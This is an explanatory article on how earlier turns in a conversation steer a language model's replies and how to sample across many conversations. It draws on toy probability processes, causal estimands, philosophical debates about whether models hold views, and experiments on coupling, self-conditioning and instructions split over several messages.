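# How Earlier Turns Steer a Language Model's Replies, and How to Sample Across Conversations

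## What it means for a reply to depend on the conversation

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in a text and writes a reply to it. That text includes the user's latest question and the whole conversation before it: the earlier questions, the model's own answers, any instructions about how to behave and any document the user has pasted in. A change to any of these can change the reply. Asking a model forty questions in one conversation therefore doesn't produce forty independent observations, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that early testing concentrated on isolated prompts with no conversation before them.

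### How a model produces a reply

A language model works in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. If *h* stands for the history, meaning all the text the model receives before it writes, and *y* for a reply made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then the probability of that reply is

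p(y | h) = p(y₁ | h) × p(y₂ | h, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | h, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The expression p(y | h) means "the probability of *y* given *h*". It gives a probability for every reply the model could write at that point, and a transcript shows one reply drawn from that distribution.

The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5 the software squares them, giving 0.36 and 0.16, or about 69% and 31% after rescaling. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of drawing "yes" approaches 1, and engineers call this limit greedy decoding. A model at temperature 0 can give the same answer a hundred times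 even when the underlying probabilities are not far from even.

The history includes the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message and is usually written by the company that runs the service. Many chat products also store notes from a user's past conversations and insert them into new ones. When this memory is on, a new chat already has a history, even if it looks empty on screen. The rest of the history is made up of turns, each of which is one message by the user or the model.

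The model retains nothing from one turn to the next. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so their programs must send the full conversation with every request. OpenAI describes its text requests the same way. (Anthropic is also testing a feature that stores the conversation on its servers for a short time, so developers don't have to resend it, but the earlier turns are still part of the history.) Each message in the history is labeled with a role. According to OpenAI's documentation, system instructions take precedence over the user's, and messages labeled "assistant" are presumed to come from the model. But Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns may be synthetic, so an experimenter can insert into the history an answer that the model never gave and see what follows.

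### The conversation as a path through a tree

The possible conversations form a tree whose root is the starting text, including the system prompt and stored memory. The root has one branch for every first message the user might send. Each of those messages leads to one branch for every reply the model might write, and the tree keeps branching this way with each turn. Each point in the tree is a history, and a trajectory is the path one conversation takes from the root to a tip. Even if the user's questions are fixed and the model has only two possible answers to each, ten questions produce 1,024 possible trajectories.

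The user's messages have probabilities too. Write q(u | h) for the chance that a given user sends message *u* after history *h*. A conversation that starts from *h*₀ and runs through message *u*₁, reply *y*₁, message *u*₂ and reply *y*₂ then has probability

q(u₁ | h₀) × p(y₁ | h₀, u₁) × q(u₂ | h₁) × p(y₂ | h₁, u₂)

where *h*₁ is everything up to and including *y*₁. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) spells out the loop in this formula: the model's reply depends on the full history, the user's next message depends on that reply, and the model's next reply depends on both. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) puts the model's half of it simply, in that a response is the output of one turn and part of the input to later ones. The user's side of a transcript is therefore partly a product of how the model's earlier draws happened to fall. Researchers who need many conversations often let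 a second language model, a user simulator, play the user, and it has its own q.

The tree gives a plain meaning to the things an investigator can do with a conversation:

- To resample is to draw a new reply from exactly the same point. The amount by which answers differ when the same history is simply run again is the retest baseline.
- To branch is to go back to some point on the path and start a new continuation there, with or without an edit.
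- A replay is a branch in which the experimenter sends the recorded later user messages again, unchanged.

A disposition is how a model tends to reply across a stated range of histories. To compute one, take a set of points at which the user has just asked the same question, give each history a weight w(h), with the weights summing to one, and average:

D(y) = Σ w(h) × p(y | h)

A model's overall distribution over replies depends on how much weight each conversation history gets. The claim "this model answers yes half the time" is therefore incomplete without the range of histories it covers, and the appropriate range depends on the kind of claim.

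A model's replies are path dependent when the probability of a reply y differs between two histories, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y | h′), even though h and h′ end in the same question. Carryover is a form of path dependence in which a behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in later turns. Late replies can also differ from early ones through persona drift, in which the model moves away from its default or assigned character during a conversation.

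A reply can depend on the whole history without depending on it much. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that models given a shortened history often performed about as well as models given all of it, in many cases because the follow-up question contained enough instruction to answer from scratch. The paper measured the quality of replies, as judged by another model. Two equally good replies can take opposite sides on a question of opinion, so the opinions a model appears to hold could still depend a good deal on earlier turns.

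### A process in which the first answer fades

Two artificial processes show why the form of the dependence matters as much as its strength. In the first, the sticky chain, a user asks a long series of yes-or-no questions. The first answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and each later answer repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The rule treats yes and no alike, so neither answer is more likely overall. The chain is a crude picture of a mechanism that *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) investigates in real models, in which the model's own earlier answer acts as evidence for the next.

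In the sticky chain, ten identical answers require nine repeats in a row, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. If the answers were independent tosses of a fair coin, the probability would be 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. A reader who assumes the answers are independent will therefore see ten yeses as near proof of a strong leaning, even though the sticky chain often produces unanimous answers.

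The influence of the first answer fades, however. It can be measured by *d*, the chance that the current answer matches the first minus the chance that it does not. At each step, a match remains a match with probability 0.9 and a mismatch becomes a match with probability 0.1, so *d* is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Since *d* starts at 1, it is 0.8ᵗ after *t* further answers, or 0.33 after five, 0.11 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. This process is a Markov chain, and 0.8 is the second eigenvalue of its table of transition probabilities. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same two-state chain to conversations with real models. Its average over six datasets corresponds to a second eigenvalue of about 0.31, so the first answer's influence lasts considerably longer in the toy example than in the models tested.

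Because the influence of the first answer fades, the share of yeses in one conversation will approach the true average of 50% if the conversation runs long enough, but it may need to be very long. In the sticky chain, the share of yeses among ten answers has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, against 16 for ten independent answers, so the ten carry slightly less information than two independent ones. After a thousand answers, the standard deviation falls to about 5 points. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* uses the statistical term pseudoreplication for the error of counting such linked answers as independent observations.

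### A process in which the first answer stays

The second process is Pólya's urn. The urn starts with two balls, one marked "yes" and one marked "no". Each answer is a ball drawn at random, which then goes back with a new ball of the same kind. The first answer is again equally likely to be yes or no. After one yes, the urn holds two yes balls and one no ball, so the next answer is yes with probability 2/3. After two yeses, the probability is 3/4. Every past answer counts equally here, whereas only the latest one counts in the sticky chain. This makes the urn closer to what happens when the whole transcript goes back into the model.

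As the draws go on, each new ball changes the mixture less, and the share of yeses settles down. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) states that the share converges to a random limit, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 if the urn starts with one ball of each kind. One conversation may settle at 80% yes and another at 15%, under the same rules and from the same start.

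The first answer's influence does not fade. If the share of yes balls is *s*, the next draw is a yes with probability *s*, and the expected share after that draw is still *s*. After a first answer of yes, the expected share is therefore 2/3 and stays there. Every later answer, whether the second or the thousandth, has a two in three chance of matching the first.

It is hard to tell the two processes apart from a single short transcript. A run of identical answers is a misleading clue, because ten in a row are less than half as likely in the urn (2/11, or about 18%) as in the sticky chain, even though history has a permanent effect only in the urn. A long transcript can also mislead, because after a thousand draws the urn's share barely moves and looks like a settled disposition. Collecting a thousand more answers from the same conversation would only make someone more confident in a number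 that is specific to that conversation.

The remedy is to start new conversations. A large enough set of them leads to a yes rate of 50% for both the sticky chain and the urn, whereas a single long conversation leads to 50% only for the sticky chain. New conversations also show how much the urn's yes rate varies from one conversation to another. Four out of five long urn conversations settle outside the range from 40% to 60%, so "yes half the time" is correct as an average over urn conversations but describes almost none of them well.

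### The term in economics, and how long the long run is

The term "path dependence" comes from economics. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used it to explain how an early and partly accidental lead left typists with the QWERTY keyboard. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how chance events can lock an economy into one technology when each technology improves as more people adopt it.

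Economists disagree about which processes count as path dependent. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, excludes any process that eventually shakes free of its past, so the urn counts and the sticky chain does not. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes between the past affecting the next outcome and the past affecting the long-run distribution of outcomes. The past affects both in the urn, but only the next outcome in the sticky chain. Page also reserves the word "path" for cases in which the order of events can matter. The urn is not such a case, because three yeses and a no leave the same balls behind in any order. The broader definition given above, which counts both processes as path dependent, suits conversations better because a skewed reply at the fifth turn still affects the user, even if the skew would have gone by the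 fiftieth.

Running the sticky chain for long enough removes the effect of where it started, but the same may not be true of real conversations. Page states the theorem that would have to apply. If a process has a fixed, finite set of states, if the rules for moving between them never change, and if every state can be reached from every other, then the process has a single long-run distribution wherever it began. A conversation does not fit these conditions well, because the history grows with each turn and the model does not return to an earlier state. Page adds that even where a single long-run distribution exists, reaching it may take so long that the prediction is meaningless.

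Friedman's urn is a variant in which each draw also adds some balls of the other kind. Pemantle notes that the share of each kind then always approaches one half, even if a draw adds 1,000 balls of the kind drawn and only one of the other. With those numbers, though, the expected lean left by the early draws shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/1001), where *n* is the number of answers. The conversation would have to become more than 10¹⁵⁰ times as long to halve that lean. Taking one answer from each of a hundred new conversations would instead typically put the average within about 5 percentage points of one half.

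## Deciding what a conversation is supposed to show

Suppose a user publishes a transcript in which a chat model, in its twelfth turn, recommends banning cars from a city centre. The user may be claiming that the model can say this, that it usually does, or that something earlier in the conversation led it to. These claims need different evidence, so the first step is to write down which one the transcript is meant to support.

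### Five kinds of claim

Let f(y) be a score for the reply *y*, here 1 if it recommends the ban and 0 if it does not. The average score after history *h* is

μ(h) = E[f(y) | h] = Σ f(y) × p(y | h)

where the sum runs over every reply the model could write, and E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. With a score of 0 or 1, μ(h) is simply the probability that the reply recommends the ban. Claims that rest on a transcript are mostly of five kinds:

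1. The model can say this: μ(h) > 0 for at least one history *h*.
2. It usually says this after this history: μ(h) > 1/2 for the particular *h* in the transcript.
3. It says this at a certain average rate over a named population of histories: the rate is E[μ(h)], the mean over histories *h* drawn from a population D.
4. One feature of the history causes it: E[μ(h⁺) − μ(h⁻)] > 0, where *h*⁺ is a history from D with the feature and *h*⁻ is the same history without it.
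5. It says this whatever the history: μ(h) ≥ 1 − ε for every *h* in a stated set, where ε is a small tolerance.

(The disposition D(y) defined earlier is the average in the third claim, worked out for one particular reply. Here D on its own means the population of histories, with their weights.)

A single genuine transcript proves that the model can produce a particular reply. For most purposes this is a weak result, because a language model gives every token some probability. Almost any text is therefore possible unless the software removes unlikely tokens before sampling. One transcript is enough when a single occurrence would do the harm, as with working instructions for a poison. One history with a low μ(h) refutes the claim that the model produces the reply whatever the history. Conversations that agree with that claim cannot prove it while any history in the set remains untried.

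The same data can support one claim and not another. For example, an investigator might collect 1,000 conversations that all end with the same question, whether the city should ban cars from its centre, and record one reply from each. Before the final question, half the conversations are about air pollution and half are about shopkeepers' trade. In some of them, the user has already spoken in favour of the ban.

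| Subject so far | User has favoured the ban | Conversations | Replies recommending the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Yes | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Air pollution | No | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Shop trade | Yes | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Shop trade | No | 400 | 80 (20%) |

The model can recommend the ban, and it does so in 55% of conversations from a population with this mix. If nine in ten conversations were about shops, the same rates would average 27%, and we would conclude that the model usually doesn't recommend the ban. The choice of D therefore needs its own justification.

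Within each subject in the table, the model recommends the ban equally often whether or not the user has favoured it. Across all subjects, however, it recommends the ban in 76% of the conversations in which the user has favoured it and in only 34% of the others, which could be mistaken for flattery. The whole gap is accounted for by the subjects discussed. Of the users who favoured the ban, 80% had been talking about pollution, against 20% of the rest, and the model recommends the ban in 90% of conversations about pollution and 20% of the others: (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.42. The subject therefore seems a more likely cause than the user's opinion, although conversations about pollution may also differ from the others in ways the table doesn't show.

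The table also does not show what the model usually says after any single history. The first row covers 400 different histories with one reply each. We would expect 360 recommendations of the ban if every history gave a 90% chance of that reply, but we would also see 360 if 360 of the histories always led to it and the other 40 never did. Finding out what usually follows a particular history requires sampling more replies to that same history.

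### Causes inside a conversation

The causal claim is the hardest of the five to define, because "the conversation caused it" can mean several things. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) separates these meanings for experiments in which people talk to a chatbot and then report their attitudes. It calls each one an estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The outcome here is the model's reply rather than the person's attitude, but both result from the same back-and-forth of messages.

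Their running example is a study that randomly assigns people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot and then asks them about democratic institutions. Suppose a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil chatbot. The therapist soon calms the conversation down, while the troll insults the chatbot and the exchange escalates. Only the troll has an uncivil conversation, although both people were assigned to the uncivil condition.

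In the table below, Y(x) is the outcome a person would have if *x* happened, and each formula compares *x* with an alternative *x*′.

| What the study compares | Formula | Question in the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to a condition | E[Y(z) − Y(z′)] | Does being put in the civil group matter? |
| Opening message | E[Y(a₀) − Y(a₀′)] | Does a rude first message matter? |
| Policy, the rule that turns a history into the chatbot's next message | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What happens if this chatbot replaces that one? |
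| One message, given the history before it | E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)] | Would a rude reply at this point have mattered? |
| The whole conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | What if the person had had that conversation and not this one? |
| A feature of the conversation | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Does incivility matter? |
| Cumulative exposure to a feature | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | Do ten rude turns matter more than one? |

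Random assignment is enough to measure the first three if the chatbot applies the same rule to everyone and does not learn from earlier participants. The policy in the third row corresponds to the model's reply distribution p(y | h), including its system prompt and temperature. A policy effect is therefore an average over all possible conversations, which may have little in common.

The other four are harder to measure because the history is both an outcome of earlier turns and a cause of later ones. The troll's temperament shapes the troll's first message, which becomes part of the history that shapes the chatbot's next message. The same temperament also affects the troll's opinion of democratic institutions. So people who receive a hostile message at the third turn differed from the others before the study began, even though a coin toss decided which chatbot they met. Fresh and Shin show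 that the raw difference in outcomes is the effect of the message plus a bias from the different histories in which it appeared. In the car-ban example, the message has no effect, and the entire 42-point gap is bias.

What an investigator should hold fixed depends on which effect they want to measure. To measure the effect of a message at the fifth turn, they must keep the history before that turn the same. To measure the total effect of the opening message, they must let the later turns change, because the opening message has part of its effect through them. Holding them fixed would remove some of that effect. A replay holds the user's later messages fixed, even if a real user would by then have written something else.

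Another difficulty is that features of a conversation come bundled. An uncivil conversation may also be longer and more emotional, so even a study that randomises whole messages may not isolate incivility. Experiments on models have the same problem. Inserting "I favour the ban" into a history adds an opinion, but it also makes the history longer and portrays the user as someone who volunteers opinions.

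Fresh and Shin propose, as one remedy, letting the conversation run to a chosen turn and randomising the next message. The result then applies to the points where the researcher intervened. They also describe averaging a message's effect over kinds of context. In their illustration, an uncivil message does great harm in a civil conversation, a little in a middling one and almost none in a hostile one. The average effect depends on how common each kind of conversation is, so a causal claim, like a claim about an average rate, needs a named population.

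Fresh and Shin point out that a real history can be so specific that it occurs only once, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Experiments on chat models can avoid this problem because a model, unlike a person, can be returned to the moment before the fifth message. Researchers can give the model exactly the same history a hundred times with that message and a hundred times without it, and so measure μ(h⁺) − μ(h⁻) for a single history.

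### What might hold a view

All five claims are about replies. People who share transcripts often also want to claim that the model holds a certain view, but researchers disagree about what would be holding that view. Each position suggests a different range of conversation histories to study.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a player of many characters, more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part in advance. At any moment many characters fit the text so far, each with some probability, and they call this distribution a superposition. In their view, a character can display beliefs and goals, but the underlying model has none of its own, and no "true authentic voice" lies beneath the roles.

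They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user tells the model to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all of its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits. If it had settled on an object at the start, it would have named the same one both times. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise and compares it to a "surprise version" described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the answer also takes shape only through the questions.

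Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a stricter version on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model was told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so the runs could not contain different choices. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the text stated the choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

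Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that the difficulty does not depend on how capable the model is. They consider a chat agent that sees only the public conversation. Suppose the letters on display are C, A, a blank and E, and the player guesses V. The right response is yes if the secret word is "cave" and no if it is "cage". The history is identical in both cases, so the agent has only one distribution of replies and cannot be right in both. An agent that always played "cave" would escape the argument, but it would not be choosing a new word for each game. Baldelli and colleagues found that a private working memory restored consistency, as Shanahan and colleagues had suggested in a footnote. The hidden reasoning that many models produce before they answer did not help in standard chat interfaces, because these discarded it between turns.

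If a user asks at the twelfth turn what the model really thought at the third, the model's answer is sampled given the whole conversation up to the twelfth turn. To find out what the model was likely to say at the third turn, an investigator has to branch the conversation there and sample new replies.

Still, secret objects are only an analogy for opinions. Many objects fit a game of twenty questions about equally well, but training may have made one opinion far more likely than the others, in which case regenerating the reply would produce the same opinion nearly every time. Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about the base model, before the further training that turns it into an assistant.

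That further training is central to the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*, published at Anthropic. They agree that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and in the forum version, *the persona selection model*, they compare it to an actor or author. Later training draws out and refines one character, the Assistant, and a user who talks to a chatbot is talking to that character. On this account the Assistant holds the views, so the appropriate D contains only histories in which the model is playing the Assistant. If a user has persuaded the model to play a villain, the villain's replies are weak evidence about the Assistant's views.

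This restriction needs an independent test, because an investigator who assumes the Assistant was absent whenever a reply came out wrong makes the claim impossible to refute. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, require a persona to be a stable profile that an observer can identify again in another context, and they look for one in the model's internal activations. They suggest that the holder of a view could be either a persona within one conversation or a persona across all of a model's conversations.

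In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues instead that users address something tied to a single conversation, which he calls a thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a thread as a series of running copies of a model, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. Chalmers ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to the thread, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as if it believed something, whether or not it really does. He admits that simple systems have quasi-beliefs too, such as a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment.

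According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers arrives at the thread by elimination. He rules out the model because it is an abstract mathematical function, does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one context to another. He rules out a piece of hardware because one conversation may pass from a server in New York to another in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. He considers a single model's run through a conversation too narrow because some services switch models partway through.

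Two investigators could correctly report different numbers for the same model if one attributes the view to the thread and the other to the model. In the urn process, one conversation may settle at 80% yes although the average over conversations is 50%. If the thread holds the view, 80% correctly describes that thread, and a new conversation is a different subject, like the next person in a survey. If the model holds it, or a persona that spans conversations does, the 80% is mostly an accident of the early draws, and 50% is the number to report.

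The idea of a thread has critics. Congdon objects that one instruction to act as a villain can invert a thread's quasi-beliefs, and doubts that a state so easily reversed should be called psychological. Beckmann and Butlin object to the idea that a thread can survive a change of model. When Claude wrote a second line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found an internal plan for the word "rabbit" before the line began. A different model that took over mid-line would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line differently. The philosopher Jonathan Birch goes further, arguing that successive steps of processing have too little in common for any lasting interlocutor to exist. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues against Birch that it is plausible that the characters in conversations have minds. Researchers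 can make any of the five claims about replies without settling this dispute, as long as they specify which histories the claim covers.

### The reply that people vary too

Dispositionalists about belief hold that believing something means being disposed to speak and act in certain ways across many situations. They can point out that people also say one thing to a colleague and another to a parent, and we don't conclude that they have no views. A model whose replies vary with earlier turns might likewise have a view, but express it unevenly.

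Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put part of this reply to the test. They note that the contradictions researchers have found in models, such as giving different answers to differently framed versions of a problem, occur in people too. Their question is whether one hidden number, *z*, can account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. The number lies between 0 and 1 and represents a degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assume that

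log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

so the chance of a yes moves in only one direction as *z* rises. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet.

They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is good evidence that answers can vary with the framing of a question and still reflect something stable.

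The 16 prompts varied the question about a case but not the turns before it, so the result does not show that a view survives a long conversation. When Smolin and Wilder let models reason and then branched from that reasoning, the inferred beliefs shifted meaningfully as the reasoning progressed. They conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running instance from those of the base model.

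So the dispositionalist reply defeats the argument that a model has no views simply because its answers vary. But it doesn't support the claim that a model will say a particular thing regardless of the earlier turns, and one transcript still can't measure a disposition. The comparison with people is also imperfect. Someone who contradicts themselves at work and at home usually remembers both occasions, and a friend can ask them to reconcile the two. A model with no stored memory can't recall one conversation during another, and on Chalmers's view the two conversations don't even have the same speaker. Where the comparison does hold, it is a reason to sample more, because a psychologist who wanted to know a person's attitude would not rely on one answer given at the end of one long conversation.

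## How a model's own earlier answers steer its later ones

Suppose a model says that chess is a sport, and when the user then asks whether chess is physically demanding, it says yes. The first answer may have caused the second, or a loose idea of what counts as a sport may have produced both. The transcript alone doesn't show which happened, because the model wrote both answers. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by inserting the first answer instead of letting the model write it.

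### Forcing the first answer

Marcus Armstrong did this in *Written Once, Read Differently* with 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine from the inside. The test covered 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups. Each category had its own six yes-or-no questions. For chess, the questions were whether it is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, and dangerous. Pairing every question with every other, in both orders, gives 30 pairs per entity and 3,600 in all.

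Each test conversation began with a system prompt instructing the model to answer a short opinion survey as a randomly selected adult, using one word. The first question followed, then an inserted "Yes" or "No" labeled as the model's own answer, then the second question. The prompt included no instruction to keep the answers consistent. The two versions of a conversation differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from it.

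Armstrong calls the size of this difference the coupling. If *p* is the probability of a yes, the log-odds of a yes are L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the coupling of two questions is

κ(q₁, q₂) = L(yes to q₂ | "Yes" to q₁) − L(yes to q₂ | "No" to q₁)

A coupling of 0 means that the first answer makes no difference to the second. A coupling of 1 means that the odds of a yes on the second question are about 2.7 times as high after a yes as after a no. Suppose a model is evenly split on the second question, and the two possible first answers push it equally far in opposite directions. With a coupling of 1, it says yes about 62% of the time after a yes and 38% after a no. The same coupling has little effect on these percentages when the model is nearly certain. If it starts at 99% yes, it says yes 99.4% of the time after a yes and 98.4% after a no.

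Nineteen of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been trained further to follow requests. When asked the second question alone, these models gave their answer at least 99% probability in about two-thirds of the pairs. Even so, switching the first answer changed the probability of a yes to the second question by an average of 9 percentage points in the median tuned model. The averages ranged from 6 to 22 points, except in the very small Qwen3-0.6B, where the average was 71.

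In 15 of the 19 tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so an earlier yes usually made a later yes less likely. In the sticky chain, by contrast, a yes always makes the next yes more likely. Some of the negative coupling in the tuned models is reasonable, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. But these results mean that a model's replies can be strongly path dependent without showing carryover.

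### The commitment direction

As a model processes a token, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Armstrong recorded these numbers at the inserted answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted one list from the other. The difference is the commitment direction for that question. The conversation contained only the first question, so the direction can't include anything about the second.

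Even so, the more similar the commitment directions of two questions, the more positive their coupling tended to be. The rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models, measured on entities that Armstrong had set aside for testing. They were still 0.27 to 0.68 after a correction for similarity in the text and in the model's state before it answered, so similar wording explains only part of the pattern.

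The directions for different questions also overlap heavily. Armstrong averaged them into one shared direction per model, then removed it by setting the model's position along that direction to the average for ordinary text. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction left most or all of it. This is good evidence that the coupling depends on the shared direction and is not merely correlated with it.

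Removing the direction also made Gemma-2-27B about fifteen times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Leaving the first token untouched avoided nearly all of this damage in 18 of the 19 tuned models. But Qwen3-4B still kept only 66% of its answers to questions asked on their own, and Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60%. The direction therefore seems to carry part of a model's general leaning toward yes or no, as well as a trace of its last answer.

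What the trace does depends on the second question. Armstrong added a fixed step toward "Yes" along the shared direction and checked whether the model became more or less likely to say yes to the second question. If it became less likely, the question reads the direction in reverse. Three of the models were available both before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | Questions read in reverse before tuning | After tuning |
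|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 43% |

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later tuned release of Qwen3 4B, the figure was 96%. The experiment does not show why tuning has this effect. Tuned models may tend to treat successive questions as alternatives, so that answering yes to one makes a yes to the next less likely. The meaning of the questions can't fully explain the effect, because changing only the system prompt changed the 2507 release's behaviour. Coupling was positive in 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The measured effect of a model's answers on one another may therefore change, and even reverse sign, under a different system prompt.

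The experimenter supplied all of these first answers, and each was a single word. A model might be more likely to stick to an answer that it had argued for over three paragraphs, or less likely to stick to one that it would never have given. The largest model had 73 billion parameters, and none of the models tested was a closed commercial model such as GPT or Claude. The comparison of models before and after tuning covers only three pairs.

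### Mistakes in the history

Arithmetic questions have right answers, so they can show whether a model's earlier answers make its later ones worse. Survey questions about chess can show only that one answer affects another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to five-letter words. In every turn the user supplied a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task is easy, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time.

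The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier outputs so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. They scored each addition separately, so a model that correctly added the new number to a wrong total still got credit. This avoided counting an old mistake again at later turns.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Even with no errors in the history, it was somewhat lower than at turn 1, so length alone reduces accuracy and errors reduce it further. Sinha and colleagues call the further drop caused by errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to predict the most likely next text, since a history full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

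But reasoning does not always solve the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a failed draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. The draft generally still influenced the structure of later attempts, even when the model had correctly judged it to be wrong. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, remained far below its normal performance.

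A model can also repeat an earlier mistake exactly. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after the user or the model had already given wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. Some repetition is expected, because a model may favor the same wrong option each time, but the effect also appeared with mistakes that the models had been unlikely to make at the start. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one. In 2023, researchers described a related pattern called hallucination snowballing, in which a model states something false and then makes more false claims to support it.

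### Instructions given in pieces

In ordinary use, the model's early replies go wrong without anyone planting errors, because the user hasn't yet explained everything. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in 2025, by taking tasks that models can do from a single message and splitting them across several. In one school math problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit Josh made on his home, then gives the price, the repairs and the increase in separate messages. A user simulator decides which piece to reveal next.

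They used six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and summarizing documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

Running ten conversations per instruction let the researchers separate aptitude from unreliability, which an average score combines. Each conversation received a score from 0 to 100. For one instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. The researchers then averaged each measure over all instructions.

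Suppose a model attempts ten instructions ten times each and succeeds in 60 of the 100 conversations. It might solve six instructions every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine instructions six or seven times out of ten and the last one never, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. The average is 60 in both cases, but in the second, success on those nine instructions depends on how the conversation goes.

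Real models moved toward the second pattern. Splitting the instructions reduced average performance by 39%. Aptitude fell by only about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical instruction, the gap between a good conversation and a bad one was 50 points. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

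Lowering the temperature did not help much with split instructions either. It cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with single messages, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 with split instructions, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Commercial models are not perfectly deterministic at temperature 0, and one different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

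Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to premature answers. In their account, a model guesses at details the user hasn't given yet, writes a complete solution and then builds on it when it should start again. In the coding and math tasks, conversations had an average score of 31 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it first did so in the last fifth. But the models, rather than the researchers, chose when to answer, so the early and late groups may have contained different problems. Later attempts also had more information to work with. Correct programs were 27% longer after a split conversation than after a single message, which suggests that they still contained parts of earlier attempts.

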